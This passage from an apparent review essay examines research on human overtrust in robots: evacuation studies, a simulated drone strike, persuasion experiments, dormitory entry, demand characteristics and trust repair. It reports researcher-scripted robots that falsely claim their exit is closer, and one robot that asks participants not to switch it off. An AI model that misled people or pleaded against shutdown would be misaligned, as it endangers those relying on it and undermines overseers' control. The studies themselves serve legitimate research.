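| Someone else had changed the robot's information | 35 | 12 (34%) |
| Other reasons | 27 | 20 (74%) |

Human error was the most common explanation, but only 36% of participants gave it. A combined 40% blamed either the robot or what somebody else had entered into it. Most people therefore did not assume that the robot was infallible, contrary to what a strong version of Wagner's explanation would predict.

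The evidence better supports a weaker version of the claim, because people's explanations closely matched their choices. Those who blamed the user were about twice as likely to choose the robot's time as those who blamed the robot or another person. But participants explained their choices only after making them, so some may have looked for a reason to justify them.

The researchers also varied how much the robot explained, which partly avoids this problem. One version of the robot only restated the time, while the other gave details from its records, including a change that someone had made on an iPad through a family sharing account. With the second version, the share of participants who blamed the user fell from 50% to 22%, and the share who blamed someone else's change rose from 5% to 35%. If what participants blamed determined their choices as the table suggests, the share choosing the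 robot's time should have fallen by about 15 percentage points. It fell by 10 points, from 69% to 59%. With 88 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 4, so the result is compatible with both the predicted effect and no effect.

Nearly half of the people who blamed the robot would still have taken the medicine when it told them to. Wang and colleagues call this overtrust and suggest that accepting an instruction takes less mental effort than questioning it. There are less worrying explanations. Participants were relying on the memory of a character in a video, and people would probably be less willing to give up a memory of their own. Many may also have thought that taking a medicine an hour early would do no harm.

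Nor can mistaken beliefs explain cases like Aroyo's "Wicked Professor" experiment, in which people complied although they thought the robot was wrong.

### Random advice about whom to kill

People may defer to machines more generally, even when the advice is worthless. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this with a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had unlimited time to recall which symbol it had carried.

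After participants made an initial choice, a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible and told them the final decision was theirs. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) adds that the researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation left by a drone strike, and urged them to treat the simulation as real.

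| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First identification was correct | 72% | 65% |
| Changed identification when the robot agreed | 1% | 2% |
| Changed identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Fired or withdrew against their first identification when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Final identification was correct when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

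Participants seem to have taken the task seriously. They changed their minds less readily after first identifying the target as a civilian than after identifying it as an enemy, which suggests they were reluctant to kill even in a simulation.

The reversal rates are high, but nobody told participants whether they had been right, so they had no way to discover that the advice was random. Holbrook and colleagues think participants might reasonably have suspected a fault from how often the robot disagreed, but that would have been difficult because a competent robot would have disagreed almost as often. If a person and a competent robot are each right 72% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in 2 × 0.72 × 0.28 ≈ 40% of rounds, or about five out of 12, compared with about six for the random robot.

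It was also reasonable for participants to switch if they thought the robot was the better judge. There were only two possible answers, so when the participant and the robot disagreed, exactly one of them was right, and the best policy was to side with whoever was usually more accurate. In the online experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.85. Those who thought the robot was much more capable than themselves were the most likely to switch. People also mainly changed answers they were unsure of. In the laboratory, their average confidence was 49 out of 100 in the answers they changed after a disagreement and 66 in those they kept.

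The participants' error, then, was to rate the robot so highly when almost all they knew about it was its own statement that it could process images. The drone result therefore looks more like another case of overestimating a robot's ability than a separate habit of obedience. Holbrook and colleagues similarly conclude that people changed their minds at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, and not simply to conform. However, participants rated the robot after the task, so someone who had repeatedly deferred to it might have given it a high rating to justify doing so.

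People's trust in a machine depends more on its accuracy when they can see results. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes experiments in which participants made decisions with a machine's advice, such as whether items from a production line were faulty, and then learned the right answer. In such experiments, people trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones. Evacuees are more like the drone operators, because they learn whether a robot's directions were good only after following them.

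The drone experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show that people deferred because the advice came from a machine. Someone who is only half sure of an answer might change it just as often for a stranger. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, did compare a robot adviser with a human one. Participants often doubted the robot's moral understanding, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them mentioned following it blindly, though few people would describe their own behaviour that way. Together, the studies suggest that deference depends on the question, because people can readily imagine a machine being better than they are at remembering pictures but not at judging right and wrong.

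### A robot in charge

The Georgia Tech researchers also suggested that their robot had become an authority figure, which people were more likely to trust under time pressure. If so, a robot without a sign or an official role should attract fewer followers. The experiment could not test this because every participant saw the same "Emergency Guide Robot" sign. In the online mazes, the robot had a sign only in the emergency version, where a smaller share of people chose it at the start than in the version with a money bonus. The stakes also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the sign's effect, but it does not suggest that the sign made people obedient.

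Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, varied a robot's role directly, though not in an emergency. Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot, either was the experimenter or assisted a human who was in charge. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, they recruited 32 people aged 18 to 41 and randomly assigned half to each role. Participants worked on difficult attention and memory tasks, and Pepper tried to persuade them to change their answers.

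Pepper was more persuasive as an assistant than in a role with authority, the opposite of what the authority explanation predicts. Saunderson and Nejat also gave it control over money, which they call real authority to distinguish it from the formal authority of a role. Pepper then persuaded people more by offering rewards than by imposing penalties. The researchers suggest that people may not accept a robot as a legitimate authority, may find it domineering, or may feel that it threatens their autonomy.

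The experiment had only 16 people in each role, too few to settle the matter. Pepper may have been more persuasive as an assistant because having a human superior gave it more authority and made its suggestions seem more credible. *Authoritative Robots* argues that robots in experiments generally get their authority from people, for example when someone introduces the robot as a legitimate experimenter or builds an android that looks like a famous professor.

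Persuading someone that an answer is wrong also differs from giving an order. Authority can make people comply without changing what they believe, so it may matter more for odd requests than for evacuations, where following the robot puts their own safety at risk. Researchers could easily test the role of authority in an evacuation by repeating the roundabout guidance and covering the sign for half of the participants.

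### Stress and the search for company

Stress could make people more likely to follow a robot in two ways. Fear and haste might narrow their attention, so they overlook an exit sign or never consider leaving without the robot. Frightened people might also want company, and in an empty corridor the robot is the only company. If either explanation is right, more people should follow the robot as an emergency becomes more frightening.

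Some Georgia Tech participants said they had looked almost only at the robot and had not noticed the exit sign. This is the best evidence that stress narrows people's attention, but the smoke and the brightly lit robot could have had the same effect on someone calm.

Nayyar and Wagner cite the fire researcher Kuligowski's finding that panic is rare in emergencies and that people tend to form crowds and leave in a calm and orderly way. Such research does not support the idea that people follow the nearest guide out of terror. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, a later paper by Nayyar and Wagner (2023), adds that most emergencies begin with confusion and a search for information. Other evacuees' behavior often determines when and how quickly a person leaves.

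A confused person may follow a robot without panicking, or even reasoning badly, because they are looking for information and a robot pointing to a door provides some. But Nayyar and Wagner acknowledge that in some emergencies people freeze or blindly comply with obviously wrong information, so panic, though rare, can't be ruled out in every case.

One result from the virtual reality laboratory also fits information seeking better than panic. UC Merced reports that in one simulation, more than half of the participants delayed evacuating because the robot told them to stay. A panicking person would be more likely to run. Wanting company could still have played a part, since those who waited did so with the robot.

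Stress is not necessary for overtrust. The drone operators changed most of the answers that the robot disputed, even though they had no deadline and Holbrook and colleagues write that the task was not particularly stressful. At the University of Hertfordshire, people in a quiet house poured orange juice into a plant when a robot asked them to.

It is less clear whether stress adds to overtrust. In the online mazes, people were less likely to go back to a bad robot when their simulated survival was at stake than when they were playing for a dollar, the opposite of the prediction. But a countdown on a screen may raise the stakes without causing much fear. A proper test would give everyone the same faulty robot and the same choice of exits, and vary only how frightening or urgent the situation was.

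The simulation that Holbrook and colleagues built records pupil size and grip strength, which could show whether the most frightened people are also the most likely to follow the robot. Kennesaw State University's *New research examines trust in AI as first responders train* (2026) describes related work by the psychologist Hansol Rheem on how people perform with a robot teammate when they are anxious and short of time.

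### Responding to a robot as if it were a person

In UC Merced's virtual emergencies, 69% of participants followed a humanoid robot towards danger, and 49% followed a plainer one. This may be because people treat a robot much as they would a person when it presents itself as a humanlike social agent, as Saunderson suggests in the University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*. They may find it rude to walk away from the robot, or assume it means well.

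The drone study found a much smaller effect. Its online participants met one of three robots: an animated humanoid that spoke and gestured, a motionless machine with a camera that spoke the same words, or the same machine with its verdicts in a text box. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identifications in 67.9% of cases with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the text version. Conversation therefore added three or four points, and the humanoid body added nothing. In the laboratory, having a life-sized humanoid in the room rather than on a screen also made no difference.

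Holbrook and colleagues suggest that trust depends on how well a robot seems to suit its task. A box with a camera already looks suited to recognising images, so a face and arms would not make its advice seem better. In an evacuation, however, a humanlike body might make a robot seem more able to understand what is going on and look after people. If so, human likeness affects trust partly by changing how competent people believe the robot is.

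Other evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues compared an unsociable version of their healthcare robot with a sociable one that greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations and gestured as it spoke. Seventy percent of participants chose the sociable version's time, compared with 58% for the unsociable version, a gap that could be due to chance. According to Georgia Tech's account of Sidney Scott-Sharoni's doctoral research on AI agents, a robotic manner is better than a relatable one at getting people to comply.

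If people treat a humanlike robot as a person, they might also take offence at its mistakes. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues studied this in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (2026). Fifty men each talked in person to Pepper, a robot controlled by a hidden operator, for part of a session of about two and a half hours. Half met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, nodded and gestured. The other half met one that spoke the same words but did not move.

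In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, Pepper behaved well in the first two interactions and badly in the third. Each interaction began with small talk. The participant then chose the most useful of three objects for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for one of the other two. He also ranked five paintings and could revise the ranking after hearing Pepper's critique. In the third interaction, Pepper interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked the participant to repeat himself and gave illogical reasons for its advice.

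After the errors, the robot's influence on the men's choices fell by more than half, and their self-reported trust dropped sharply whether or not the robot was expressive. Accounts differ on how much expressiveness added to the damage. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. According to Drexel University, the loss of trust carried through to the men's decisions only with the expressive robot. In an article for general readers, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) write that the errors reduced trust and influence with both robots, and that expressiveness changed how participants' brains responded. The safest conclusion is that the errors did damage with both robots, and may have done somewhat more with the expressive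 one.

The biological measurements suggested that people reacted to the robot socially. When the expressive robot misbehaved, activity rose in parts of the prefrontal cortex that people use to reason about other minds. Participants with more oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding, trusted the robot less. Topoglu and colleagues interpret the higher oxytocin as a sign of vigilance. But *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* notes that oxytocin also rises with stress and that even an unfamiliar laboratory may increase it. A robot that keeps interrupting is irritating, so the higher oxytocin may partly reflect stress. The analyses that linked brain activity, oxytocin, trust and behaviour were exploratory, and further checks supported them only weakly.

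These results can be consistent with the UC Merced finding that more people followed the humanoid. Topoglu and colleagues measured how much influence a robot lost by making errors, while the UC Merced experiment measured how many people followed each robot after errors and had no group that saw a faultless one. Suppose, with invented starting figures, that 90% of people would have followed a faultless humanoid and 60% a faultless plain robot. If errors reduced those shares to 69% and 49%, the humanoid lost 21 points and the plain robot 11, although the humanoid still led more people into danger.

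The experiments also did not all vary the same feature. The two versions of Pepper had the same humanoid body and differed only in manner. Pepper also behaved badly while giving its advice, so participants who rejected an illogical argument may simply have judged the argument on its merits, whereas the virtual guide made its wrong turns before the emergency. At Georgia Tech, too, people disregarded the robot only when it went wrong during the fire itself.

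Topoglu's results are harder to reconcile with Manor and colleagues' experiment, in which students searched for cubes with a robot dog. Attentive behavior helped the dog keep its influence after it made mistakes, but expressive behavior did not do the same for Pepper. The type of mistake may explain the difference. The dog searched badly but kept paying attention to its partner, while Pepper nodded and made eye contact as if listening, and then interrupted. A friendly manner may lead people to excuse incompetence but make rudeness more jarring. Researchers would need to test both kinds of error with both kinds of manner to find out.

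### When there is a crowd to follow

In Nayyar and Wagner's online office experiment, most participants did not keep following a robot when other people went a different way, even when the robot had made no mistakes and led the way itself. This suggests that robots do not command special obedience. When the robots stood still and pointed, 87% of participants went with the crowd after good guidance and 90% after bad guidance.

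People may have joined the crowd because they wanted to do what others were doing, or because they thought the others knew the way out. Nayyar and Wagner point out that the crowd's movement gave participants information that the other groups did not have. A person might weigh the two sources of advice and decide that a dozen office workers probably know their own building better than a robot does.

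However, people do not always follow a crowd instead of a robot. At UC Merced, 59% of participants followed the robot towards danger while other people escaped through nearby exits. That robot told participants to follow it, whereas the one in the online office never spoke, and the crowd there was more conspicuous. No experiment has yet varied the crowd and the robot's behaviour together in virtual reality, so it is unclear which of these differences matters most.

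Direct comparisons with human advisers also give little reason to think that robots have a special influence over people. In the experiments where a coach urged participants to keep practising, they obeyed a human coach for longer than a robot. At Georgia Tech, participants had no crowd or human guide to follow in the corridor. The only other people they had dealt with were the experimenters, who had asked them to follow the robot.

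## Whether participants trusted the robot or the experimenters

Participants may have trusted the experimenters more than they trusted the robots. Students who followed a robot down a smoky corridor in the Georgia Tech study may have assumed that the researchers would keep them safe. Visitors who poured orange juice into a plant in the University of Hertfordshire study may have complied because they thought the strange request was part of the experiment.

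A participant might think that the danger isn't real, that the researchers want people to follow the robot, or that a university would not put a useless robot in charge of an evacuation. Someone in a real fire could also hold the last belief. For example, passengers might assume that an airport had tested its guide robot, and so overtrust it if it was faulty. But the other two beliefs come from being in an experiment. If they explain the results, we can learn little from the results about real emergencies.

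Even a slight wish to cooperate with the experimenters could lead a participant to follow the robot. In the earlier invented example, following the robot carried a risk of 6 units and following the exit sign a risk of 2. If a participant thinks there is only a 5% chance that the emergency is real, those risks shrink to 0.3 and 0.1. Following the robot is then the better choice for anyone whose dislike of spoiling the study outweighs the difference of 0.2 units.

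### Volunteers who would not stop adding

The classic evidence for this kind of cooperation comes from research on hypnosis. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) wanted to know whether hypnosis gives an experimenter more control over people than an ordinary experiment does. Orne's team needed a task that unhypnotised people would refuse or soon give up.

The researchers gave volunteers about 2,000 sheets of random digits and asked them to add up each pair of neighbouring numbers, which took 224 additions per sheet. The experimenter took away each volunteer's watch and promised to return eventually. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. The researchers then made the work openly pointless. After each sheet, volunteers picked up a card that told them to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next one. Every card said the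 same thing, but people still tended to continue for several hours. When asked afterwards, volunteers gave the task a purpose, such as testing their endurance.

In another demonstration, Orne's team asked acquaintances for a favour and then told them to do five push-ups. They typically asked why. The team gave the same instruction to people who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment, and they typically asked where to do the push-ups.

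Orne argued that volunteers want to be useful to science, so they try to work out what a study is about and behave accordingly. He called all the cues that convey the researchers' hypothesis the study's demand characteristics. They include campus rumours, the way researchers recruit people, the laboratory itself and the procedure. Orne believed no experiment is free of them, because people who know a study has a purpose will always guess at it.

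These were informal pilot tests with only three or four people in each group, but they closely resemble the odd requests in the Robot House, since tearing up a sheet of finished sums is as senseless as watering a plant with orange juice. Yet about a third of the people at Hertfordshire did not pour the juice, whereas Orne could not find a task that volunteers would refuse. Tearing up the sheets harmed nobody, and some people may stop cooperating when they could damage someone else's property.

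Demand characteristics do not always lead participants to follow the robot. Robinette expected people at Georgia Tech to stop following a robot that had guided them badly, so a participant who guessed this and wanted to help should have walked to the front door. Those who followed the robot can't have been trying to confirm the researchers' hypothesis, unless they guessed it wrong. But they may have followed it simply because the experimenters had asked them to.

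### What participants said and how frightened they were

Judging by their explanations, participants seem to have trusted the robot. Students at Georgia Tech said they trusted it because its sign identified it as an emergency guide, according to The Daily Dot. But someone at the university had presumably put the sign there, so the students may have been trusting whoever made it.

Orne also gives a reason to doubt what people say after an experiment. Participants know that admitting they saw through the study may lead researchers to discard their results, and researchers don't want to lose data. Both therefore have a motive not to ask or say too much, which Orne calls a "pact of ignorance". Orne recommends starting with an open question about what the study was for and refusing to accept "I don't know". In Orne's experience, most students then turn out to have had a definite theory. The Hertfordshire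 researchers did not ask an open question of this kind.

Fear seems harder to fake. Holbrook's team reports that participants took the virtual shooting seriously. 홍 writes that the UC Merced researchers attribute their results partly to extreme stress, which narrows people's attention and makes them want support.

But people can be frightened and still trust an institution to keep them safe. Passengers scream on a roller coaster even though they are confident the operator has checked the brakes. A racing heart in a virtual fire shows that the scene is frightening, but it doesn't show that the person believes the university would let them get hurt.

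The way an experiment is presented can even produce signs of distress. Researchers had reported that people deprived of light and sound for hours suffered mental disturbances. Orne and a colleague put volunteers in a well-lit room for four hours with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. Some had to sign alarming release forms and were given a red panic button. The 10 people in the control group had no button and learned that they were controls. On 13 of 14 measures, the people with the panic button showed more of the supposed effects of deprivation, though nobody had deprived them of anything. A difference this large across the measures would arise by chance about one time in 1,000.

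Those participants were not necessarily pretending, because expectations can produce real experiences. The virtual reality experiment gave people similar cues. As an ethical precaution, the research assistants warned participants about possible emergencies, so participants knew that one could be part of the programme.

### A virtual robot that ran the experiment

Nobody headed for danger once the virtual robot shut down, so people were not walking towards fire or gunfire simply because they took the scene for a game. But participants who were only doing what they thought was expected of them would have behaved the same way. In Holbrook and colleagues' procedure, the robot did much of an experimenter's work. It explained the task, encouraged participants to practise walking in the headset, showed them around the buildings and later directed them to the final questionnaires. When the robot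 says "follow me", the instruction appears to come from the experimenters. When it announces that it will power down, participants have no instruction left to obey and are free to look after themselves.

Participants had practised leaving on their own, so they knew they could ignore the robot. But people may do what they think a researcher wants even when they know they don't have to.

Participants could also guess that the study was about their reaction to the robot, because they rated it in the first building and again after it got lost in the second. Orne points out that any student who takes the same test before and after some event will realise that the researchers expect a change. It was harder for participants to guess whether the researchers hoped they would keep following the robot.

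Comparing the two robots gives better evidence that trust in the university does not fully explain the result. The same university ran both versions, and participants had the same reasons to think they were safe, but 69% followed the humanoid and 49% followed the plainer robot. Trust in the university could still explain much of the 49%, because that many participants followed the robot even without a humanoid body.

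### Students who had not signed up for anything

Researchers can approach people outside the laboratory to find out what they do when no experimenter has asked for their help. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories on several evenings in March 2016. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which asked students who came to the door to let it in. The students had not met the researchers or agreed to take part in a study. The researchers told them about the study afterwards and asked for permission to include them.

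Letting the robot in was against the rules. Signs at the doors warned residents not to admit strangers, and less than a week earlier all students had received an email about thieves who got in by following people. The robot also had a camera.

In some trials, the robot carried a box of cookies and the logo of Robot Grub, a delivery company the researchers had invented, and said it was making a delivery. In others, it waited inside and asked to be let out. The study covered 108 people in 72 trials.

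| The robot's request | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave the building | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| To enter, with no disguise | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| To enter, delivering cookies | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The 19% gives the sceptics some support. At Hertfordshire, about two-thirds of participants poured the juice, whereas most people who met the undisguised robot alone, with no experiment to explain its request, left it outside. The requests were very different, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of being in a study, but it is in the direction Orne's work predicts.

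The cookie-delivery result is evidence against the sceptics' view that participants trusted the experimenters rather than the robot. Three-quarters of the people who were alone let the delivery robot in, although no researcher had asked them to do anything. A plausible reason was evidently enough. Almost everyone the researchers asked thought the robot was delivering cookies, while many people who met it without the disguise called the situation "weird" and could not tell what it was there to do.

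Groups were also much more likely than individuals to let in the undisguised robot, perhaps because each person felt reassured by the others or because the group found it funny. One participant in the delivery version admitted to helping the robot only so they could share the video on Snapchat.

It is less clear that security worries held people back. If they had, people should have been more willing to let the robot out than in. Among individuals, 40% let it out and 19% let it in. Booth and colleagues conclude that individuals were equally likely to do either, because this difference was not statistically significant. But with so few people, the true difference could be anywhere from about 15 points in the opposite direction to 57 points in the expected one.

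People helped the robot in 13 of the 15 trials in which somebody mentioned that it might be a bomb (seven of eight individuals and six of seven groups), compared with 29 of the other 57 trials (51%). Booth and colleagues say that participants did not seem to be joking, and suggest that they may have expected someone else, such as the dormitory's security guard, to deal with the threat. If so, trust in the university influenced their decisions even outside the laboratory.

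The bomb result does not show that suspicion made people more helpful. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.078), and the interview may have contributed to it. The researchers asked people who had helped what concerns they had, but asked people who had refused why they refused. Someone who had just let the robot in might list a bomb among several worries, while someone who had refused might say only that they didn't know what the robot was for. Some people may also have thought of a bomb only when the interviewer asked.

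Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, but by Wagner's definition, a person who lets in a robot they suspect is a bomb does not trust it, so the result is better evidence of compliance without trust. General trust in machines did seem to matter somewhat. People who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to help the robot (a correlation of 0.38), although they gave their ratings after deciding whether to help.

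Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, reports that only one person considered whether the robot had permission to enter. That person seems to be the student who asked the robot whether it had a swipe card. The robot repeated its request, and the student's group let it in.

The dormitory study therefore shows that strangers will do a robot a risky favour even when no experimenter vouches for it. But the robot had made no mistakes, the danger was uncertain, and opening a door is much easier than walking towards a fire, so the study cannot show whether people outside a laboratory would follow a robot that had just led them the wrong way.

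### Comparisons with people, signs and loudspeakers

To learn whether obeying a robot is special, researchers need to know how people respond to the same instruction from another source. At Georgia Tech, the natural comparison would have been a staff member pointing to the back door or a loudspeaker telling people to use it. No published evacuation experiment seems to have made this comparison. The physical study by Nayyar and colleagues compared different robot methods. Nayyar and Wagner compared a robot with a simulated crowd running the other way, but the crowd gave no instructions.

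Researchers have compared robots and people as supervisors of other tasks. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* describes an experiment in which a small humanoid robot told people to keep renaming computer files. The batches grew from 10 files to 5,000, and 46% of participants continued for the full 80 minutes even after indicating they wanted to quit. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of experiment and found a smaller gap between robot and human supervisors.

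In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) repeated Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiment, in which an experimenter orders participants to give a "student" what they believe are electric shocks. According to Science in Poland, current rules allow the use of only the first 10 switches, up to a supposed 150 volts. The student received no shocks.

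| Task | Obeyed a human | Obeyed a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming files for 80 minutes | 86% | 46% |
| Tedious task in Maj and colleagues' experiment | 75% | 63% |
| Giving every permitted "shock" | about 90% | about 90% |

If people were obeying only the institution, it should not matter who or what gave the orders. The shock experiment fits that prediction, but the file experiment does not, because people obeyed the robot about half as often as the human even though the same university backed both. In a follow-up with the same file task, 38% obeyed a disc-shaped robot and 50% obeyed a computer server with lights and sounds, so a humanlike body apparently added little to a machine's authority.

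None of these comparisons suggests that people obey robots more readily than humans. People may obey a faulty human guide more readily than a faulty robot, but nobody has tested this. If nearly everyone followed a security guard who had just led them into the wrong room, the Georgia Tech result would mainly be evidence of how people respond to guidance in a fire, rather than to robots in particular.

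Booth and colleagues cite a report on a roughly comparable test with humans in place of the robot. In 1999, undercover agents tried to follow airport employees into restricted areas and succeeded in 71 of 75 attempts (95%). That is far above the undisguised robot's 19% in the dormitory study, but an adult in an airport corridor has a more obvious reason to be there than a robot at a dormitory door.

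People often overlook signs. In one field experiment, only 38% of those who did not know the building noticed the exit sign on their way out. A robot with lights and moving arms could therefore attract more followers than an ordinary sign just because it is easier to see. A fairer comparison would use an equally bright moving arrow, or a loudspeaker that gave the robot's exact words.

In another study, an experimenter told 106 participants to turn off a robot at the end of a joint task, but when the time came, the robot asked them not to. A third of them left it on. They disobeyed the experimenter's explicit instruction, but they may have suspected that the robot's request was the real test. They may also have left it on out of sympathy, without trusting its judgement.

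### How to separate the two explanations

A conflict of this kind would be useful in an evacuation study. An experimenter could tell participants at the start to leave by the front door if an alarm sounds. The robot would later guide them badly and, after the alarm, point to the back. Anyone who followed it would be disobeying the experimenter, so a high following rate would be hard to explain as ordinary cooperation. Some participants might still decide that the robot's newer instruction replaced the old one, or that the researchers had planned the contradiction.

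A better design would also make the robot seem unrelated to the study. Participants would finish a reading test, get paid and hear that the experiment was over. As they left, a robot that seemed to belong to the building's owner would offer to show them to the lobby, then take a wrong turn. The alarm would sound a few minutes later. For a comparison group, the experimenters would introduce the same robot as part of the study and ask participants to follow it. If far fewer participants followed the robot when it seemed unrelated to the study, much of the original effect probably came from the experimental setting.

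Participants in both groups would still be in a university building and might expect it to be safe. Researchers could reduce this problem by running a version of the study during fire drills in ordinary offices, where people have not volunteered for a psychology experiment. Many would recognise the drill, so the study would be a poor test of fear, but they would have no researcher to please.

To find out whether it matters that the guide is a robot, other participants would get the same guidance from a person or a loudspeaker. Each guide would first make the same mistake with half of its participants and no mistake with the rest, and another group would have no guide. If people followed all three guides equally often after a mistake, the cause would probably be a general tendency to accept directions. If they forgave the robot's mistakes more readily than the person's, that would suggest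 special trust in machines.

Such an experiment would need more than 1,100 people, ten times as many as the largest physical evacuation experiment so far. It would have 12 groups, because each of the three guides would be tested with and without earlier mistakes and with and without a link to the study. Each group would need about 95 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 59% to 39%. Testing only whether the faulty robot's link to the study matters would take two groups, or about 190 people.

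Researchers could take one of Orne's precautions with much less effort. They would describe the whole procedure to people who had not taken part, show them the robot and the corridor, and ask what they thought the study was about and what they would do. Cooperation would be a plausible explanation for the real participants' behaviour if most said they would follow the robot because that was obviously the task, but much less plausible if most said the researchers wanted to see whether they would be sensible enough to leave by the front door.

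## Apologies, explanations and warnings as remedies

A robot can win back trust with a few words, even if it guides people no better than before. This makes overtrust harder to correct, because an apology is much easier to program than reliable navigation. Researchers have also spent much of their effort on trust repair, which means restoring trust after a mistake, although many people in the physical fire and the virtual emergencies kept following the robot without any such repair.

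### Apologising at the moment of decision

In a 2015 online study by Robinette and colleagues, a simulated robot led people to an office meeting room. Participants then read that a fire alarm had gone off, and they had 30 seconds to get out. The robot guided them towards an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away. Without any message, 71% of people followed the robot if it had earlier taken them straight to the meeting room, and 24% did if it had made a detour through another room.

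The other groups also saw the bad guidance, but their robot displayed a speech bubble, either straight after the mistake or during the emergency.

| Message | When it appeared | Did more than 24% follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Apology for the slow trip | Straight after the mistake | Not significantly |
| Promise to guide better "next time" | Straight after the mistake | Not significantly |
| Apology for the slow trip | During the emergency | Yes |
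| Promise to guide better "this time" | During the emergency | Yes |
| "This exit is closer" | During the emergency | Yes |
| Empty bubble | During the emergency | Not significantly |

*When Should a Robot Apologize?* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) gives combined figures for apologies and promises: 40% of people followed the robot if the message came straight after the mistake, and 79% if it came during the emergency. A message during the emergency therefore made a robot that had guided people badly about as persuasive as one that had guided them well.

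Early messages may have helped a little too. The 40% comes from 59 people, and if early messages had no effect, a gap at least that large between them and the group with no message would arise by chance about one time in 18. The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises than for apologies, because early and late apologies did not differ significantly in their effect. Robinette and colleagues suspect that a promise about "next time" is unconvincing because there may never be a next time, whereas "this time" commits the robot to something definite.

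The robot's claim that its exit was closer is more worrying than the apologies. It gave people a practical reason to choose the robot's route, but the two exits were about equally far away, and nobody checked. Checking would have taken some of the 30 seconds. Still, participants had just watched the robot take a needless detour, so they had little reason to trust its judgement of distances.

The size of these effects is uncertain because the researchers excluded the 29% of otherwise valid participants who could not pick out the robot's message from a list afterwards. The two groups without a speech bubble kept 56 and 58 people, while the others kept 25 to 41. The 24% therefore describes nearly everyone in its group, but the 79% describes only people who noticed and remembered the message. In a real corridor, some people would pay no attention to the robot's apology.

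Nayyar and Wagner repeated the experiment and found a similar gap. In their study, 23% followed the robot after an early message and 70% after a late one. They excluded even more people, 234 out of 558, for failing the same kind of check. The late message stayed up while the robot was in view, so people who followed the robot had more time to read it and were probably more likely to pass the check. That would inflate the share of followers among the people who weren't excluded. But in another group the message vanished after five seconds and 68% still followed, so this bias can hardly explain the whole effect.

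The replication also tested possible reasons for the effect of timing. Shortening a survey between the mistake and the emergency increased the share of participants who followed the robot after an early message by 11 percentage points and reduced it after a late message by the same amount. This would make sense if people's memories of both the apology and the mistake fade quickly, but either change could easily be due to chance. The effect of removing the emergency was clearer. When participants only had to leave the building, 42% followed the robot after an early message and 50% after a late one, a gap of 8 points compared with 47 in the emergency. A difference this large between the two gaps would arise by chance about one time in 80. Nayyar and Wagner suggest that people under time pressure notice only a few cues, so a message in front of them influences them more.

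Both experiments took place on a computer screen, where a detour discouraged many people from following the robot. In Georgia Tech's in-person fire simulation, everyone who had seen the detour followed the robot even though it hadn't apologized, so trust repair cannot explain that result. But trust repair could undo the caution that people do show after a robot makes mistakes.

### Explanations that contain little information

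A robot can also give people a reason to follow it now, without mentioning its earlier mistake. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) tested this in the online office where a crowd runs one way and the robot points the other. After leading everyone on a detour, the robot asked 238 people whether they would like to follow it, using one of four wordings. The group that received no message came from the researchers' earlier experiment.

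| What the robot added to its request | Share who followed |
|---|---|
| No message at all | 12% |
| Nothing, only the request | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The claim to know the closest exit nearly quadrupled the share of people who followed the robot. As in the 2015 study, the claim was misleading because both exits were equally far away. The robot had shown no sign of knowing the building well, but participants could not compare the routes before choosing one.

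The researchers included "because I am a robot" to see whether people respond to a sentence that is phrased as an explanation but tells them nothing new. They took the idea from a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that such empty reasons made people more likely to grant a request. The evidence for that effect is weak here, because the empty reason added only three percentage points to the bare request, and even the rise from 12% to 25% was not statistically significant. Some of that rise may have come simply from asking people.

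The experiment also does not show that a claim to authority works. Adding the word "emergency" to the empty reason made a difference of seven points, which could easily be due to chance. The clearest results are that the closest-exit message worked better than both silence and the bare request.

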